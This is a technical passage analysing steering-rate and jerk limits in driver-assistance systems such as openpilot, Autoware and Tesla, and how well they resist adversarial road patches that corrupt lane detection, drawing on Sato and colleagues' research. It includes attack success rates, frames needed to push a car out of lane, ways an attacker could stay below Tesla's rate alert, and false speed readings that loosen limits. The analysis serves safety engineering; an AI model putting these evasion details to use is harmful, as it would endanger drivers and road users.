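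A car with such a tight limit could not follow ordinary bends at normal speeds. The Criticality Metrics entry gives a target of 0.1 g per second, or about 1 m/s³, for safety in curves. If a car enters a bend at 65 mph and its lateral acceleration rises at 1 m/s³ for two seconds, it reaches 2 m/s², which corresponds to a radius of about 420 metres. Even with its camera working perfectly, a car limited to 0.28 m/s³ would run wide on this bend and cross the lane line after 1.8 seconds.

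The car could start turning early, but then it would drift towards the inside of the bend. It could also slow down. The jerk needed to follow a given bend grows with the cube of speed, so the car would have to take this one at about 43 mph instead of 65.

A tight limit on lateral acceleration would not solve the problem either. To keep the deviation under 0.735 metres for 2.5 seconds, that limit alone would have to be 0.24 m/s². Regulation 79 would not permit this, because it requires manufacturers to declare a maximum of at least 0.8 m/s² for cars travelling between 100 and 130 km/h. A lane-centering system has to steer hard enough to be useful in bends, and that is also hard enough to take the car out of its lane before a slow driver reacts.

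Even the existing ceiling can be too low for some bends. In February 2020, the United Kingdom proposed letting lane-centering systems exceed it when a car could not otherwise stay in its lane, such as in a tightening curve. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) lists the proposal as superseded. AVERE, a European electric-vehicle association, also proposed changes to the ceiling. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party was divided on these changes in 2020, and the Netherlands opposed a revised version in 2021.

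### One second or two and a half

Sato and colleagues used an average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds to judge whether their road patches worked quickly enough. comma's rules for openpilot imply a much faster driver, because they allow the car to deviate by a metre after 0.9 seconds of the maximum permitted steering. If comma's figure is rounded to one second, the two figures give jerk limits that differ by a factor of about sixteen.

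American road engineers commonly assume a reaction time of 2.5 seconds when they calculate how far ahead drivers must be able to see in order to stop. They chose this figure to cover about nine drivers in ten, so it is closer to a slow driver's reaction time than to an average one. Alert drivers who expect to brake typically react in about 0.7 seconds, and surprised drivers often take around 1.5 seconds.

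These figures are for braking, in which a driver sees a hazard and moves a foot. A driver with their hands on the steering wheel can feel it turn and may resist almost at once, so one second is plausible. But a driver with their hands off the wheel must notice that the car is drifting, decide that the system is wrong, and take hold of the wheel. Simulator studies of drivers taking over from automation commonly find average times of two to three seconds, and much longer times for people absorbed in something else.

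The UN regulations don't guarantee that the driver's hands are on the wheel. Regulation 79 allows up to 15 seconds without hands on the wheel before the first warning, and up to 30 seconds before an alarm sounds. Tesla has asked European regulators for permission to drop hands-on warnings while a camera monitors the driver.

A reaction time of one second therefore seems reasonable for an attentive driver who is holding the wheel. It is too optimistic for a claim that drivers will catch every error, which has to cover slow and distracted drivers too. For that claim, 2.5 seconds is better, though some drivers take even longer. Neither reaction time would have helped much against the road patches, which, when they succeeded, pushed the car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average.

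The driver also needs time to undo the error. Suppose an attack steers the car with a lateral jerk of 5 m/s³, up to a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², and after one second the driver swerves back as hard as the car allows. The car still ends up about 1.5 metres from its path at the furthest point, so even a one-second reaction would not keep it in a highway lane.

### What a tight limit costs in an emergency

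A car sometimes has to swerve to avoid a crash, and a steering limit makes it swerve more slowly. The following table compares a 2-metre sideways move to clear an obstacle under the UN limits with the same move at 8 m/s² and 40 m/s³, which represent a hard swerve on a dry road.

| | 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³ | 8 m/s² and 40 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|
| Time to move 2 m sideways | 1.4 s | 0.8 s |
| Distance travelled meanwhile at 65 mph | 42 m | 23 m |
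| Time to move 2 m and straighten out | 2.3 s | 1.2 s |
| Speed above which swerving takes less road than stopping | 52 mph | 29 mph |

The last row assumes that the car could otherwise brake at 8 m/s². Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to speed, so swerving takes less distance than braking at high speeds. The UN limits remove this advantage between 29 and 52 mph. In that range, the car would hit an obstacle that was too close to stop for but that it could have steered around without the limits.

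Regulators deal with this by applying different rules in emergencies. Regulation 79 has a separate category for emergency steering, which may begin only when the system detects a risk of collision. Its requirements restrict where the car may go, but don't include the acceleration and jerk limits for lane centering. The car may not cross a lane marking, and where there is no marking on one side, it may move at most 0.75 metres in that direction.

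Regulation 157 goes further by allowing an evasive manoeuvre to cross into another lane if this is at least as safe as braking, the system has enough information about its surroundings, and the manoeuvre does not cause another collision.

These exceptions reduce the drawbacks of the ordinary limits, but they weaken the protection against corrupted perception. If a car may steer harder whenever it detects an imminent collision, an attacker can try to make it detect one. The restrictions on where the car may go offer less help, because the car uses its perception system to find the lane markings and check that the next lane is empty. A fixed steering limit gives better protection when the obstacle is false, but makes it harder for the car to avoid a real one.

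### A limited car also recovers slowly

The UN limits slow a car's recovery from an attack, just as openpilot's limit does. If an attack steers a car at the UN limits for one second, the car is then 0.78 metres off its path, moving sideways at 2.1 metres per second, and still turning.

If clean frames return at that moment and the controller steers back as hard as the UN limits allow, the car takes another 1.9 seconds to stop moving sideways. By then, it is 4.8 metres off its path, more than the width of a highway lane. If the controller could steer back at 8 m/s² and 40 m/s³, the deviation would peak at about 1.5 metres.

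A limiter can't simply loosen its limit for recoveries, because the steering command alone doesn't show whether the car is recovering. A sharp right turn could be a correction after a false lane on the left or the start of a new error.

### Phase lag and the Gripen crashes

A rate limit can also make a control system oscillate. Suppose the controller requests a steering angle that follows a sine wave between $+A$ and $-A$ with angular frequency $\omega$. The fastest change it requests is $A\omega$. If the rate limit $R$ is well below this, the steering cannot follow the request and instead moves back and forth at the constant rate $R$, tracing a triangle wave.

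A quarter of a cycle lasts $\pi/(2\omega)$, so the triangle reaches a peak of $\pi R/(2\omega)$. The steering keeps moving towards the request until the two meet, and only then turns back. At that moment the request has passed its own peak by some angle $\varphi$ and fallen to $A\cos\varphi$. Setting the two values equal gives the phase lag:

$$\varphi = \arccos\left(\frac{\pi R}{2A\omega}\right).$$

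The formula holds when $A\omega$ is at least 1.86 times $R$. Below that, the steering follows the request for part of each cycle, and the lag is smaller.

Suppose a controller requests swings of 20 degrees either way at the steering wheel, with a full cycle every two seconds, and the rate limit is 25 degrees per second. The steering reaches only 12.5 degrees either way and lags the request by 51 degrees of phase, or 0.29 seconds. If the requested swings double to 40 degrees either way, the lag rises to 72 degrees of phase.

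The lag is dangerous because it grows with the size of the correction. A controller can be stable for small corrections because they never reach the rate limit. After a large disturbance, its corrections arrive late, so the car overshoots and the controller commands a bigger correction the other way, which lags even more. A car recovering from an attack faces this problem because it starts with a large error and its controller commands a fast correction.

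Two crashes of Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen fighter show how serious this can be. The Gripen is unstable in pitch, so its computers must constantly move its control surfaces to keep it flying. On 2 February 1989, the first prototype began to pitch up and down while landing at Linköping and crashed. On 8 August 1993, the same test pilot, Lars Rådeström, lost control of another Gripen during a display over Stockholm and ejected. He survived both crashes, and nobody on the ground died.

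In both cases, the control surfaces reached their maximum rate and the pilot's commands took effect late, so his corrections reinforced the motion. Engineers later added phase compensation to the Gripen's rate limiters, which lets the output change direction as soon as the command does, rather than only after the output has caught up with the command.

The crashes are strong evidence that rate limits can destabilise a control loop, but weaker evidence that they would do the same in cars. An ordinary car at moderate speeds doesn't need constant steering corrections to stay stable, so weaving across the lane is the more likely result. The risk would be greatest if a driver and a lane-centering system were both correcting the same error, or if the tyres were close to losing grip.

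### Tesla's request for an exemption

Tesla argues that the European limits are too restrictive for its driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), which uses a neural network trained on examples of human driving. It requested five exemptions from Regulation 171 under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which lets manufacturers seek approval for new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. One exemption would let the system exceed the regulation's limits on lateral acceleration. Tesla did not mention the separate limit on jerk in its request.

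The main evidence comes from Tesla's own fleet, which drove nearly 2 billion miles with the system in 2025. Compared with manually driven Teslas that had active safety features, cars using the system had 55 to 75 percent fewer events with lateral acceleration of at least 3 m/s². Tesla also tested the system on fixed routes in six European cities. It passed 98.9 percent of 6,974 roundabout tests, and no test on those routes produced a safety-critical event.

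Tesla acknowledges that the fleet comparison isn't a controlled experiment. It separates the data by type of road, but not by traffic, weather, time of day or difficulty of the situation. Drivers choose when to turn the system on, and they may do so more often when driving is easy, which would reduce the number of hard turns however good the system is.

These figures are weak evidence against a steering limit, mainly because they describe how the system usually drives, while a limit is meant for the rare occasions when the system is badly wrong. A system could corner more gently than people for a billion miles and still swerve at 8 m/s² the first time it detected a convincing false lane. Judging by these figures, the limit would also seldom restrict the system. Tesla's better argument is that a fixed limit could prevent a safe manoeuvre on the few occasions when the car needs one, but a count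 of hard turns doesn't show how often that happens.

When Tesla prepared this case, FSD (Supervised) was available in North America, China, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, but not in any European country. An exemption would remove the ceiling for Tesla's system without changing Regulation 171 for other manufacturers.

### When nobody is there to take over

Much of the case for tight steering limits depends on a driver who can intervene. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of car electronics, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is exposed to the situation, and how easily the people involved could control it. Becker and colleagues applied this method to lane centering at several levels of automation. A rate limit makes a hazard easier to control by giving the driver more time to react, but a car without a driver doesn't get this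 benefit.

Regulation 157 has already mostly ended reliance on the driver to catch sudden steering errors. When the system asks the driver to take over, it must normally allow at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop the car by itself. A driver given that long to respond can't be expected to catch a steering error that puts the car in the next lane after one second.

The new UN rules also cover cars with no one to take over. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the automotive-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish between systems that rely on a person to resume control and systems that don't. A car that can't rely on a person has to do all its own evasive steering, so a tight limit hampers it more in an emergency, without the benefit of giving a driver time to react.

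A limit still helps keep the ride tolerable for passengers, especially those standing in a bus, and gives people in nearby vehicles time to react to a car that moves into their lane. It also gives the car's other safety systems time to detect a problem. Those systems can react much faster than a driver, so they may not need such a tight limit.

Suppose an independent monitor detects the corruption and immediately starts the best possible recovery. To keep the car from deviating more than 0.735 metres, it must do this within 0.42 seconds at the UN limits, or within 0.22 seconds at limits of 8 m/s² and 40 m/s³. In a car that processes a frame every 50 milliseconds, the monitor has eight frames at the UN limits and four at the looser ones. If it can reliably detect an attack within four frames, a driverless car could use the looser limits and keep nearly all of its ability to swerve.

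## Limits built into openpilot and other driving systems

comma publishes openpilot's code, so anyone can check which limits it applies and where. The system runs on two processors. The main device holds the camera and the neural network, and it decides how the car should steer and brake. Its commands reach the car through a board called the panda, which has a microcontroller of its own. comma's project page *Welcome to panda* lists two chips for it, the STM32F413 and the STM32H725. Both are far too small to run the neural network, but they have enough power to check each message before it goes out.

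### The processor between openpilot and the car

According to *opendbc*, the project that contains the panda's safety code, the board sends nothing after startup until software selects a safety mode. Even then, it blocks steering commands until the driver turns on cruise control, and it blocks them again when the driver cancels cruise control or presses the brake.

The panda also checks the size of each command and how much it has changed since the last one. If a command breaks a limit, the panda drops the whole message, whereas the clamp described earlier would shorten the step and send it. openpilot's main device clamps commands before sending them, so the panda should never receive an oversized step in normal driving. comma sets the panda's limits slightly looser than the clamp's so that the panda doesn't block legitimate commands.

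The panda therefore adds little protection beyond the clamp when only the camera frames are corrupted. It helps when a bug or an intruder makes the main device send a command that exceeds the rate limit.

The check has to cover every way of steering the car. Ford's steering message has four fields: the car's offset from a path, its angle to the path, the path's curvature, and how fast the curvature changes. openpilot steers with the curvature field, and comma's safety code blocks any message in which any of the other three is nonzero, because software could otherwise use them to get around the curvature limit.

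comma's claim that functional safety doesn't depend on the neural network rests on this arrangement. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* invites owners to change the models, the tuning and even the sensors, provided they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone. In 2018, comma classed the main device's work as "quality management", the category in ISO 26262 for functions that need no special safety measures.

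No output of the network, however wrong, can push a command past the panda's limits, but that doesn't guarantee the car is safe when the network is wrong. Comma treats a bad command within the limits as a quality problem because an attentive driver can correct it, so safety still depends on the driver reacting in time.

The protection also depends on the owner not having changed the safety code. Release versions of the firmware disable some of the less restrictive modes, but owners can compile their own version with those modes included. *Safety* requires anyone who distributes a modified openpilot with changed safety code to keep the full set of safety tests and pass all of them. Otherwise, comma bans the software's users from its servers. The tests cover every line of the safety code and can show that it enforces a limit, but not that the limit is tight enough.

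### What comma wanted the limits to guarantee

In 2018, comma turned its general principles into requirements that engineers could test.

| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A completely wrong steering command | At least 1 second for the driver to react before the car deviates significantly |
| Sudden loss of steering torque in a bend | At least 1 second before, for example, the car crosses a lane line |
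| Driver steers against openpilot | Less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque at the steering wheel is enough to correct it |
| Speeding up and braking | At most 2 m/s² of acceleration and 3.5 m/s² of deceleration |

Comma's current documentation defines the first requirement as 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to produce a 1-metre deviation, a figure comma derives from ISO 11270.

A simple calculation gives a longer time than comma's figure. With a steady jerk of 5 m/s³, the standard's limit, the car reaches the acceleration ceiling of 3 m/s² after 0.6 seconds, having moved only 18 centimetres. It has moved just under 60 centimetres after 0.9 seconds and a metre after 1.1 seconds. If the jerk limit applies to a half-second average, as in UN Regulation 79, the time needed to move a metre falls to 0.88 seconds. Comma probably calculated its figure this way.

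The limits fall a little short of the 2018 requirement, because a car at these limits can reach the lane line on a highway in under a second. They meet the requirement only if crossing the line doesn't count as a significant deviation.

The requirement for bends is harder to meet. If a car cornering at 3 m/s² lost its steering torque and its wheels straightened at once, it would cross the line after 0.7 seconds. Real wheels take some time to straighten, so a real car would take longer to cross. Although comma tells developers that "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a Level 2 system, its own requirement shows that this isn't quite true in a bend.

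### Torque limits on Toyota and GM cars

Most cars that openpilot supports take a torque command. The figures below come from openpilot's code before a 2025 redesign and are in the units of each manufacturer's steering message.

| Car | Maximum torque | Largest increase per command | Largest decrease per command | Time from zero to maximum | Time from maximum to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota with openpilot's "torque" tuning | 1,500 units | 15 | 25 | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
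| Other Toyotas | 1,500 units | 10 | 25 | 1.5 s | 0.6 s |
| GM | 300 units (3 newton-metres) | 10 | 15 | 0.9 s | 0.6 s |

Over its five commands, one corrupted frame can raise a Toyota's torque by at most 75 units, or 5 percent of the maximum.

How far this moves the car depends on how strongly the car responds to torque. Suppose full torque produces a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² and acceleration is proportional to torque. Moving the car to the highway lane line would then take 23 corrupted frames if the car reaches full torque in 1.0 second, and 27 if it takes 1.5 seconds. The older document *openpilot Safety* gives 1.5 seconds for all Toyotas, so the faster setting shortened the necessary attack by about 15% on the cars that received it.

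The 2017 RAV4 also takes torque commands, so Sato and colleagues' calculation, which uses an angle limit, combines features of different cars. The torque limits give a similar number of frames, 23 to 27 compared with 21 for the angle limit at 45 mph.

openpilot also keeps the torque command within 350 units of the torque that the motor actually produces. Without this limit, the command could climb to its maximum while the motor lagged behind, and the car might then lurch when the motor caught up. On Fords, the panda similarly keeps the commanded curvature close to the measured curvature at speeds above 10 m/s (22 mph). At 25 m/s (56 mph), the permitted gap corresponds to 1.25 m/s² of lateral acceleration. Limits of this kind do little against a long attack, because the car follows the command and the gap stays small.

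### Why the steering may return faster than it leaves

The 2023 and 2024 RAV4 take steering commands as angles. openpilot sends a command every 20 milliseconds and allows larger changes in angle at low speed. Up to 5 m/s (11 mph), each command may move the steering wheel up to 0.3 degrees away from centre or 0.36 degrees back. From 25 m/s (56 mph) upwards, the limits are 0.15 and 0.26 degrees, or 7.5 and 13 degrees per second.

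In all these cars, whether they take torque or angle commands, the limits allow a steering command to return toward zero faster than it moves away. Reducing a command normally straightens the wheels and gives the driver more control over the steering, which matters when the driver is resisting a bad command. The faster return also reduces the peak deviation after an attack, by about 37 percent with the RAV4's highway limits.

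According to comma's programmers, the RAV4's steering unit faults if the torque command drops too fast, so the decrease must stay below 45 units per command. The Prius seemed to tolerate 50. openpilot's limit of 25 leaves a wide margin, which makes sense because a faulted unit may stop assisting altogether.

The RAV4's limits let steering return to centre faster than it moves away, which can help an attacker in a bend. The programmers estimated that at 75 mph the limits allow a jerk of about 2 m/s³ away from centre and about 3.5 m/s³ back. If corrupted frames showed a straight road to a car cornering at 2 m/s², the car would cross the outer lane line after about 1.1 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for an attack on a straight road.

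### The 2025 redesign

A steering rate limit that suits a highway can be too low for driving in town. At 20 mph, the RAV4's old limit works out to 13.5 degrees per second, so a quarter turn of the steering wheel takes almost seven seconds, which is too slow for many street corners.

comma changed the approach in *openpilot 0.9.9*, its release from 2025. The new check holds the maximum lateral acceleration and jerk constant at all speeds and works out the permitted steering from them. comma introduced it with support for Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, and planned to move the 2023 and later RAV4, as well as Ford and Nissan cars, to the same scheme.

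The conversion follows from the bicycle model. Let $\theta$ be the steering-wheel angle, $\gamma$ the steering ratio, $L$ the wheelbase and $v$ the speed. For small angles, a maximum lateral acceleration $a_{\max}$ and a maximum jerk $j_{\max}$ require

$$|\theta| \le \frac{\gamma L\,a_{\max}}{v^2}, \qquad |\dot\theta| \le \frac{\gamma L\,j_{\max}}{v^2}.$$

The table applies this to the 2023 RAV4, with a steering ratio of 14.3 and a wheelbase of 2.69 metres. It assumes that comma sets the new limits at the ISO 11270 values of 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³. The frame counts are for reaching the highway lane line on a straight road while the attack is still running.

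| Speed | Old limit on steering rate | Jerk this allows | Frames needed under the old limit | New limit on steering rate | New limit on steering-wheel angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 13.5°/s | 0.5 m/s³ | 42 | 138°/s | 82° |
| 45 mph | 9.3°/s | 1.7 m/s³ | 28 | 27°/s | 16° |
| 65 mph | 7.5°/s | 2.9 m/s³ | 24 | 13°/s | 7.8° |
| 75 mph | 7.5°/s | 3.8 m/s³ | 21 | 9.8°/s | 5.9° |

Under the new limits, the attack would need 20 frames at every speed. The redesign would make this car easier to attack at all four speeds, by far the most at 20 mph, but would let it steer round corners that the old limit made impossible. A car that had a fixed limit of 25 degrees per second would gain protection at highway speed, where that limit is too loose.

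The programmers' estimate of 2 m/s³ at 75 mph is about half the figure in the table. They probably allowed for tyre slip, which makes a car turn less sharply at high speed than the bicycle model predicts. With their estimate, the old limit would protect the car for 27 frames at 75 mph, and the redesign would reduce protection by more than the table shows.

comma could also choose a lower jerk limit than ISO 11270 allows. At 3 m/s³, the attack would need 23 frames at every speed, and the RAV4 could still turn its steering wheel at more than 80 degrees per second at 20 mph.

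### Limits inside the steering unit

An electric steering motor, which has about one horsepower by comma's account, can overpower a driver. The steering unit therefore restricts the commands it accepts from a driver-assistance system. According to *openpilot Safety*, Toyota's unit ignores torque commands beyond 1,500 units, and Honda's keeps the torque too low for any message to jerk the steering wheel. To keep these restrictions in force, comma's policy is to steer only with the messages that manufacturers designed for driver assistance.

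comma's programmers watched the Camry and RAV4 respond to angle commands and found that the steering unit changed its torque by at most about 1,500 units per second, whatever the speed. They concluded that this limit was stricter than openpilot's own angle limits at all speeds. If so, the frame counts above are too low for a RAV4, and loosening openpilot's limit might have little effect.

Manufacturers rarely publish such limits, which makes them difficult to rely on. Some Subarus fault when the steering turns too fast, so openpilot interrupts its torque request if the steering wheel has turned faster than 25 degrees per second for seven control frames. According to a comment in the code, the real limit probably depends on the total change in angle over a longer time. A manufacturer could also change the limit in a firmware update without telling anyone outside the company.

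Tesla's Autopilot also has a maximum steering rate. The app company Tessie's catalogue of Tesla alerts lists *APP_w041_autopilotRateSaturated*, which appears when the steering has exceeded its permitted rate over the last 250 milliseconds. The driver sees the words "Steering rate saturated". The catalogue gives fast driving on sharply curved roads as a normal cause. A false lane that made the car steer as hard as it could might also trigger the alert, but the 250-millisecond window spans five frames at 20 Hz, and an attacker who stayed just below the limit would avoid the alert.

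### Autoware, Apollo and a drive-by-wire kit

Autoware is an open-source driving system for research and commercial vehicles. All its commands to the vehicle pass through a gate, which the Autoware Foundation documents in *vehicle_cmd_gate*. The gate chooses between commands from the planning system, a remote operator and an emergency handler, then limits the chosen command.

The gate limits the steering angle, its rate of change, the lateral acceleration, the lateral jerk and the gap between the commanded and actual angles. Engineers enter values for several speeds, and the gate interpolates between them. It uses separate values when a vehicle switches from manual to autonomous driving, which addresses the problem of a limiter starting from the wrong angle.

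The Autoware Foundation intends the gate to catch abnormal values, not to smooth the ride, and recommends tuning the controller if the limits apply often. The gate also reports when it is limiting a command, which makes it more useful against an attack than a limiter that doesn't, because other software could treat a long run of limited commands as a warning. The gate checks commands independently of the planner but is part of the same software system, so an intruder who controlled the computer could presumably switch it off.

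The vehicle interface then clamps commands that exceed the vehicle's physical limits, and the vehicle makes an emergency stop if commands arrive too rarely, according to the Autoware Foundation's interface documentation. The emergency stop guards against a stalled computer, but a frozen camera wouldn't trigger it if the controller kept sending commands based on the last image.

Baidu's open-source system Apollo, by contrast, limits the steering angle only to what the steering mechanism can do, which offers no protection against a false lane at speed. The example controller settings in Apollo's *How to Tune Control Parameters* let the steering wheel turn up to 470 degrees in either direction. With that car's steering ratio of 16, the front wheels can turn about 29 degrees. This suits a car park, but at 45 mph the same angle would call for a lateral acceleration of 80 m/s², about eight times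 what tyres can provide. The limit is also part of the controller's own configuration, so it isn't an independent check.

The company Dataspeed sells kits that let researchers drive an ordinary car by computer. Dataspeed's *Universal Lat/Lon Controller User’s Guide* (2022) describes a controller inside the kit's firmware, where a fault in the researcher's planning software can't alter the code. By default, it limits lateral acceleration to 4 m/s² and yaw acceleration to 1 radian per second squared. Yaw acceleration is how fast the car's turning speed changes. With $\ddot\psi_{\max}$ for its maximum, the formulas are

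$$\theta_{\max} = \gamma\arctan\frac{L\,a_{\max}}{v^2}, \qquad \dot\theta_{\max} = \frac{\gamma L}{v}\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\gamma}\right)\ddot\psi_{\max}.$$

A fixed limit on yaw acceleration allows more lateral jerk as the car speeds up, because lateral jerk at a constant speed is roughly $v\,\ddot\psi$. The default limit allows 20 m/s³ at 45 mph and 29 m/s³ at 65 mph, four to six times the figure in ISO 11270. At 45 mph, a corrupted perception system could bring the car to the highway lane line in 0.7 seconds, or 15 frames. Users can lower the limit to 0.5 radians per second squared, but even that allows more than 5 m/s³ above 22 mph. They can also raise the lateral acceleration limit to 12.75 m/s², which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres.

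The user's computer must also resend its chosen limits at least once a second, or the controller returns to the defaults. If a team had lowered the lateral acceleration limit to 2 m/s², the limit would return to 4 m/s² after a second without that message, even if steering commands kept arriving.

A computer can bypass the controller by sending steering commands straight to the kit, since such commands take priority. *SteeringCmd* defines a message for this purpose in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common software framework for robots. The sender chooses the rate limit with each command and can set it to "unlimited". This suits researchers who want full control of a test car, but it means the limit is set by the same software it is supposed to guard against.

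| System | What it limits | Values | Where the check runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot on most Toyotas | Torque, its rate of change, and its gap to the actual torque | 1,500 units; 10 or 15 up and 25 down per command; 350 units | Main device and a separate microcontroller |
| Autoware | Steering angle and rate, lateral acceleration and jerk, gap to the actual angle | Engineers set them for each vehicle and speed | Separate component of the driving software |
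| Apollo | Steering-wheel angle | 470° in the documentation's example | Steering controller |
| Dataspeed controller | Lateral acceleration and yaw acceleration | 4 m/s² and 1 rad/s² by default | Firmware of the drive-by-wire kit |
| Direct steering command | Steering-wheel rate and acceleration | Sender chooses, up to unlimited | Firmware of the kit, with the sender's limit |

### When the speed reading is wrong

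A limit that adapts to speed is only as reliable as the speed reading. If a car is travelling at 65 mph but its limiter receives a reading of 20 mph, the formulas for the 2025 redesign would permit 10.6 times the intended lateral acceleration and jerk. With the ISO values, that is about 32 m/s² and 53 m/s³, so in practice only the tyres and the steering unit would restrain the car.

The old RAV4 limits are much less sensitive, because the low-speed limit is only twice the high-speed one. Programmers at comma calculated that applying the low-speed limits at 75 mph would allow a lateral jerk of about 4 m/s³ when steering away from centre and 4.9 m/s³ when steering back. Both are just within the ISO 11270 figure. A designer could combine the two approaches by adding a fixed cap on steering rate to the new limits, though this would make the car somewhat less agile at low speed.

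Steering units have the same weakness. Many allow high torque at parking speeds, and some hobbyists have exploited this by sending the unit a false speed of 5 mph while the car is on the highway. comma's engineers tried this in a Prius on a closed airstrip, and one of them thought the car was going to flip. They concluded that an external rate limiter couldn't make the trick safe, partly because the limiter would depend on a steering-angle sensor that wasn't designed for safety-critical use. A limiter inside the steering unit can instead calculate the steering rate from how the unit drives the motor.

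A clamp that compares each steering command with the previous one needs a reading from the steering angle sensor only when the system switches on, whereas Autoware's limit on the gap between the commanded and actual angle needs a correct reading all the time.

On Fords, openpilot compares two speed readings, one from the brake system and one from the powertrain computer. If they differ by more than 2 m/s, the panda blocks steering commands. As long as one reading is right, the other can therefore be off by at most 2 m/s while steering is allowed. At 20 m/s (45 mph), a reading that is 2 m/s too low would loosen a limit based on the square of speed by 23 percent. The comparison can't catch an error that affects both readings equally.

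Tessie's *EPASTP_a267_safeSpeedAssist* describes a Tesla alert for a missing or invalid speed signal. After the alert, the steering unit keeps assisting the driver but no longer accepts steering angles from outside. It detects the problem from failed checksums, wrong message counters and missing messages. A false speed in a correctly formed message would pass those checks.

Corrupted camera frames can't cause any of these errors if the car measures its speed at the wheels. If it instead estimated its speed from camera images and used that estimate to set its limits, one false image could both produce a bad steering request and loosen the limit on that request.

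## Attacks on lane centering that last many frames

openpilot's rate limit keeps one corrupted frame from moving a car more than a fraction of a millimetre, so Sato and colleagues needed a way to corrupt about a second's worth of frames in a row. They chose a pattern fixed to the road, which stays in view until the car has driven over it.

The car turns as the attack takes effect, so each new frame shows the pattern from a different position and angle. This is a harder problem for the attacker than keeping the pattern in view. A pattern that works only from the middle of the lane would stop working partway through, and the car could recover using the clean frames that followed.

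The researchers couldn't record these frames in advance, because the car's movement depended on the pattern they were still designing. They instead altered the frames of one ordinary drive to match the car's predicted position, so they could judge each candidate pattern by its effect over the whole sequence. They assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of the driving software, knows the car's dimensions and has already driven the same road in the same model of car.

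To test whether one pattern would work from many viewpoints, the researchers pointed openpilot's camera at a one-twelfth-scale print of their patch from 45 positions. At full scale, these positions would be 5 to 9 metres from the patch and range from the left edge of the lane to the right. openpilot requested between 23 and 26 degrees of left steering from every position, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. The steering wheel turns at the full rate limit for as long as such a request exceeds its actual angle.

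### Results on recorded drives

The main experiment used video that openpilot's dashcam had recorded in a human-driven 2017 Toyota RAV4. Sato and colleagues picked 40 ten-second clips, half from highways and half from local roads, and attacked each one twice, once to push the car left and once to push it right, for a total of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car deviated far enough to touch the lane line within 2.5 seconds, their figure for a driver's reaction time.

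The pattern came in three versions, from faint to conspicuous. The faintest succeeded in 97.5 percent of scenarios and took 0.903 seconds on average when it worked. The other two succeeded every time, in about 0.89 seconds. In a further test with 27 starting positions, the success rate was at least 88 percent, even when the car began close to the edge of its lane.

The researchers also varied the length of the patch and compared their pattern with two simpler ones. The first was optimised for a single camera view, with some random shifts and rotations added for robustness. The second was a straight white line painted across the same area, in the position that worked best.

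| Patch length | Pattern designed for the whole sequence | Pattern designed for one view | White line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

(The figure of 90.75 percent can't be exact if there were 80 scenarios, since 72 successes would be 90 percent and 73 would be 91.25.)

Sato and colleagues call the pattern designed for one view a "single-frame" attack, but it lay on the road the whole time, so the camera captured it in many frames. At 36 metres, it fooled openpilot for long enough to succeed in half the scenarios. The comparison measures how much an attacker gains by planning for the car's movement, and the gain is large, especially when the patch is short.

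### Patch length as a measure of persistence

Varying the patch length is the closest these experiments come to testing persistence directly. The near end of the patch was 7 metres ahead of the car in the first frame. At 65 mph, the car passes the far end of a 12-metre patch after about 13 frames and the far end of a 36-metre patch after about 30.

At that speed, a RAV4 needs 17 corrupted frames to reach the highway lane line while the attack is still running, and the 12-metre patch doesn't last that long. But after 13 frames at the rate limit, the car would be 38 centimetres off its path and moving sideways at 1.7 metres per second, so it would cross the line about a fifth of a second later. The shorter patch's 66 percent success rate therefore doesn't contradict the calculation.

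But a shorter patch also covers less of each image, so some of the failures at 12 metres may have come from a weaker effect per frame rather than from too few frames.

In a related experiment, Sato, Shen and colleagues divided the same 36-metre area into 15 equal pieces and covered only the most useful ones (*Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*).

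| Pieces covered | Success rate | Average time to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | 100% | 0.89 s |
| 12 of 15 | 98.8% | 0.94 s |
| 8 of 15 | 93.8% | 1.28 s |
| 6 of 15 | 76.3% | 1.63 s |

Almost any rate limit that still lets a car follow the road would also have allowed the weaker attack, shown in the last row. To drift to the highway lane line in 1.63 seconds, a car needs a steady lateral jerk of only 1 m/s³, about as much as it needs to enter an ordinary bend. At 65 mph, openpilot's limit permits eight times that.

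### How close the attack came to the limit

Sato and colleagues also connected openpilot 0.6.6 to LGSVL, a driving simulator that models the car's physics and draws the road as the camera would see it. They tested a 70-metre patch in two scenarios, one with a concrete barrier beside a highway lane and the other with an oncoming truck on a local road. The car started 50 or 100 metres before the patch, at one of nine positions across the lane. In every run, it first steered towards the middle of the lane, then veered left when the patch took effect and collided.

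The table compares the average times with the fastest times the 0.25-degree limit allows. It assumes speeds of 65 mph on highways and 45 mph on local roads, and uses the researchers' reported average maximum deviation for the simulator.

| Experiment | Fastest possible under the limit | Measured average | Average jerk as a share of what the limit permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | 0.78 s | 0.89 to 0.90 s | About two thirds |
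| Simulated highway (0.76 m) | 0.82 s | 0.97 s | About 60% |
| Simulated local road (0.55 m) | 0.94 s | 1.36 s | About one third |

On the recorded drives, the attack took only about two frames longer than the minimum. openpilot may have steered at the limit almost throughout, after a short delay while its controller built up its request. The requests of 23 to 26 degrees in the miniature test fit this explanation, because at the limit the steering wheel would have turned only about 22 degrees by the time the attack succeeded. Or openpilot may have steered slightly below the limit the whole way. The published averages aren't enough to tell which happened. The minimum would also be different if the cars drove faster or slower than assumed.

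The attack on the simulated local road, by contrast, was well short of the limit, even allowing for the time the simulated car takes to respond to steering.

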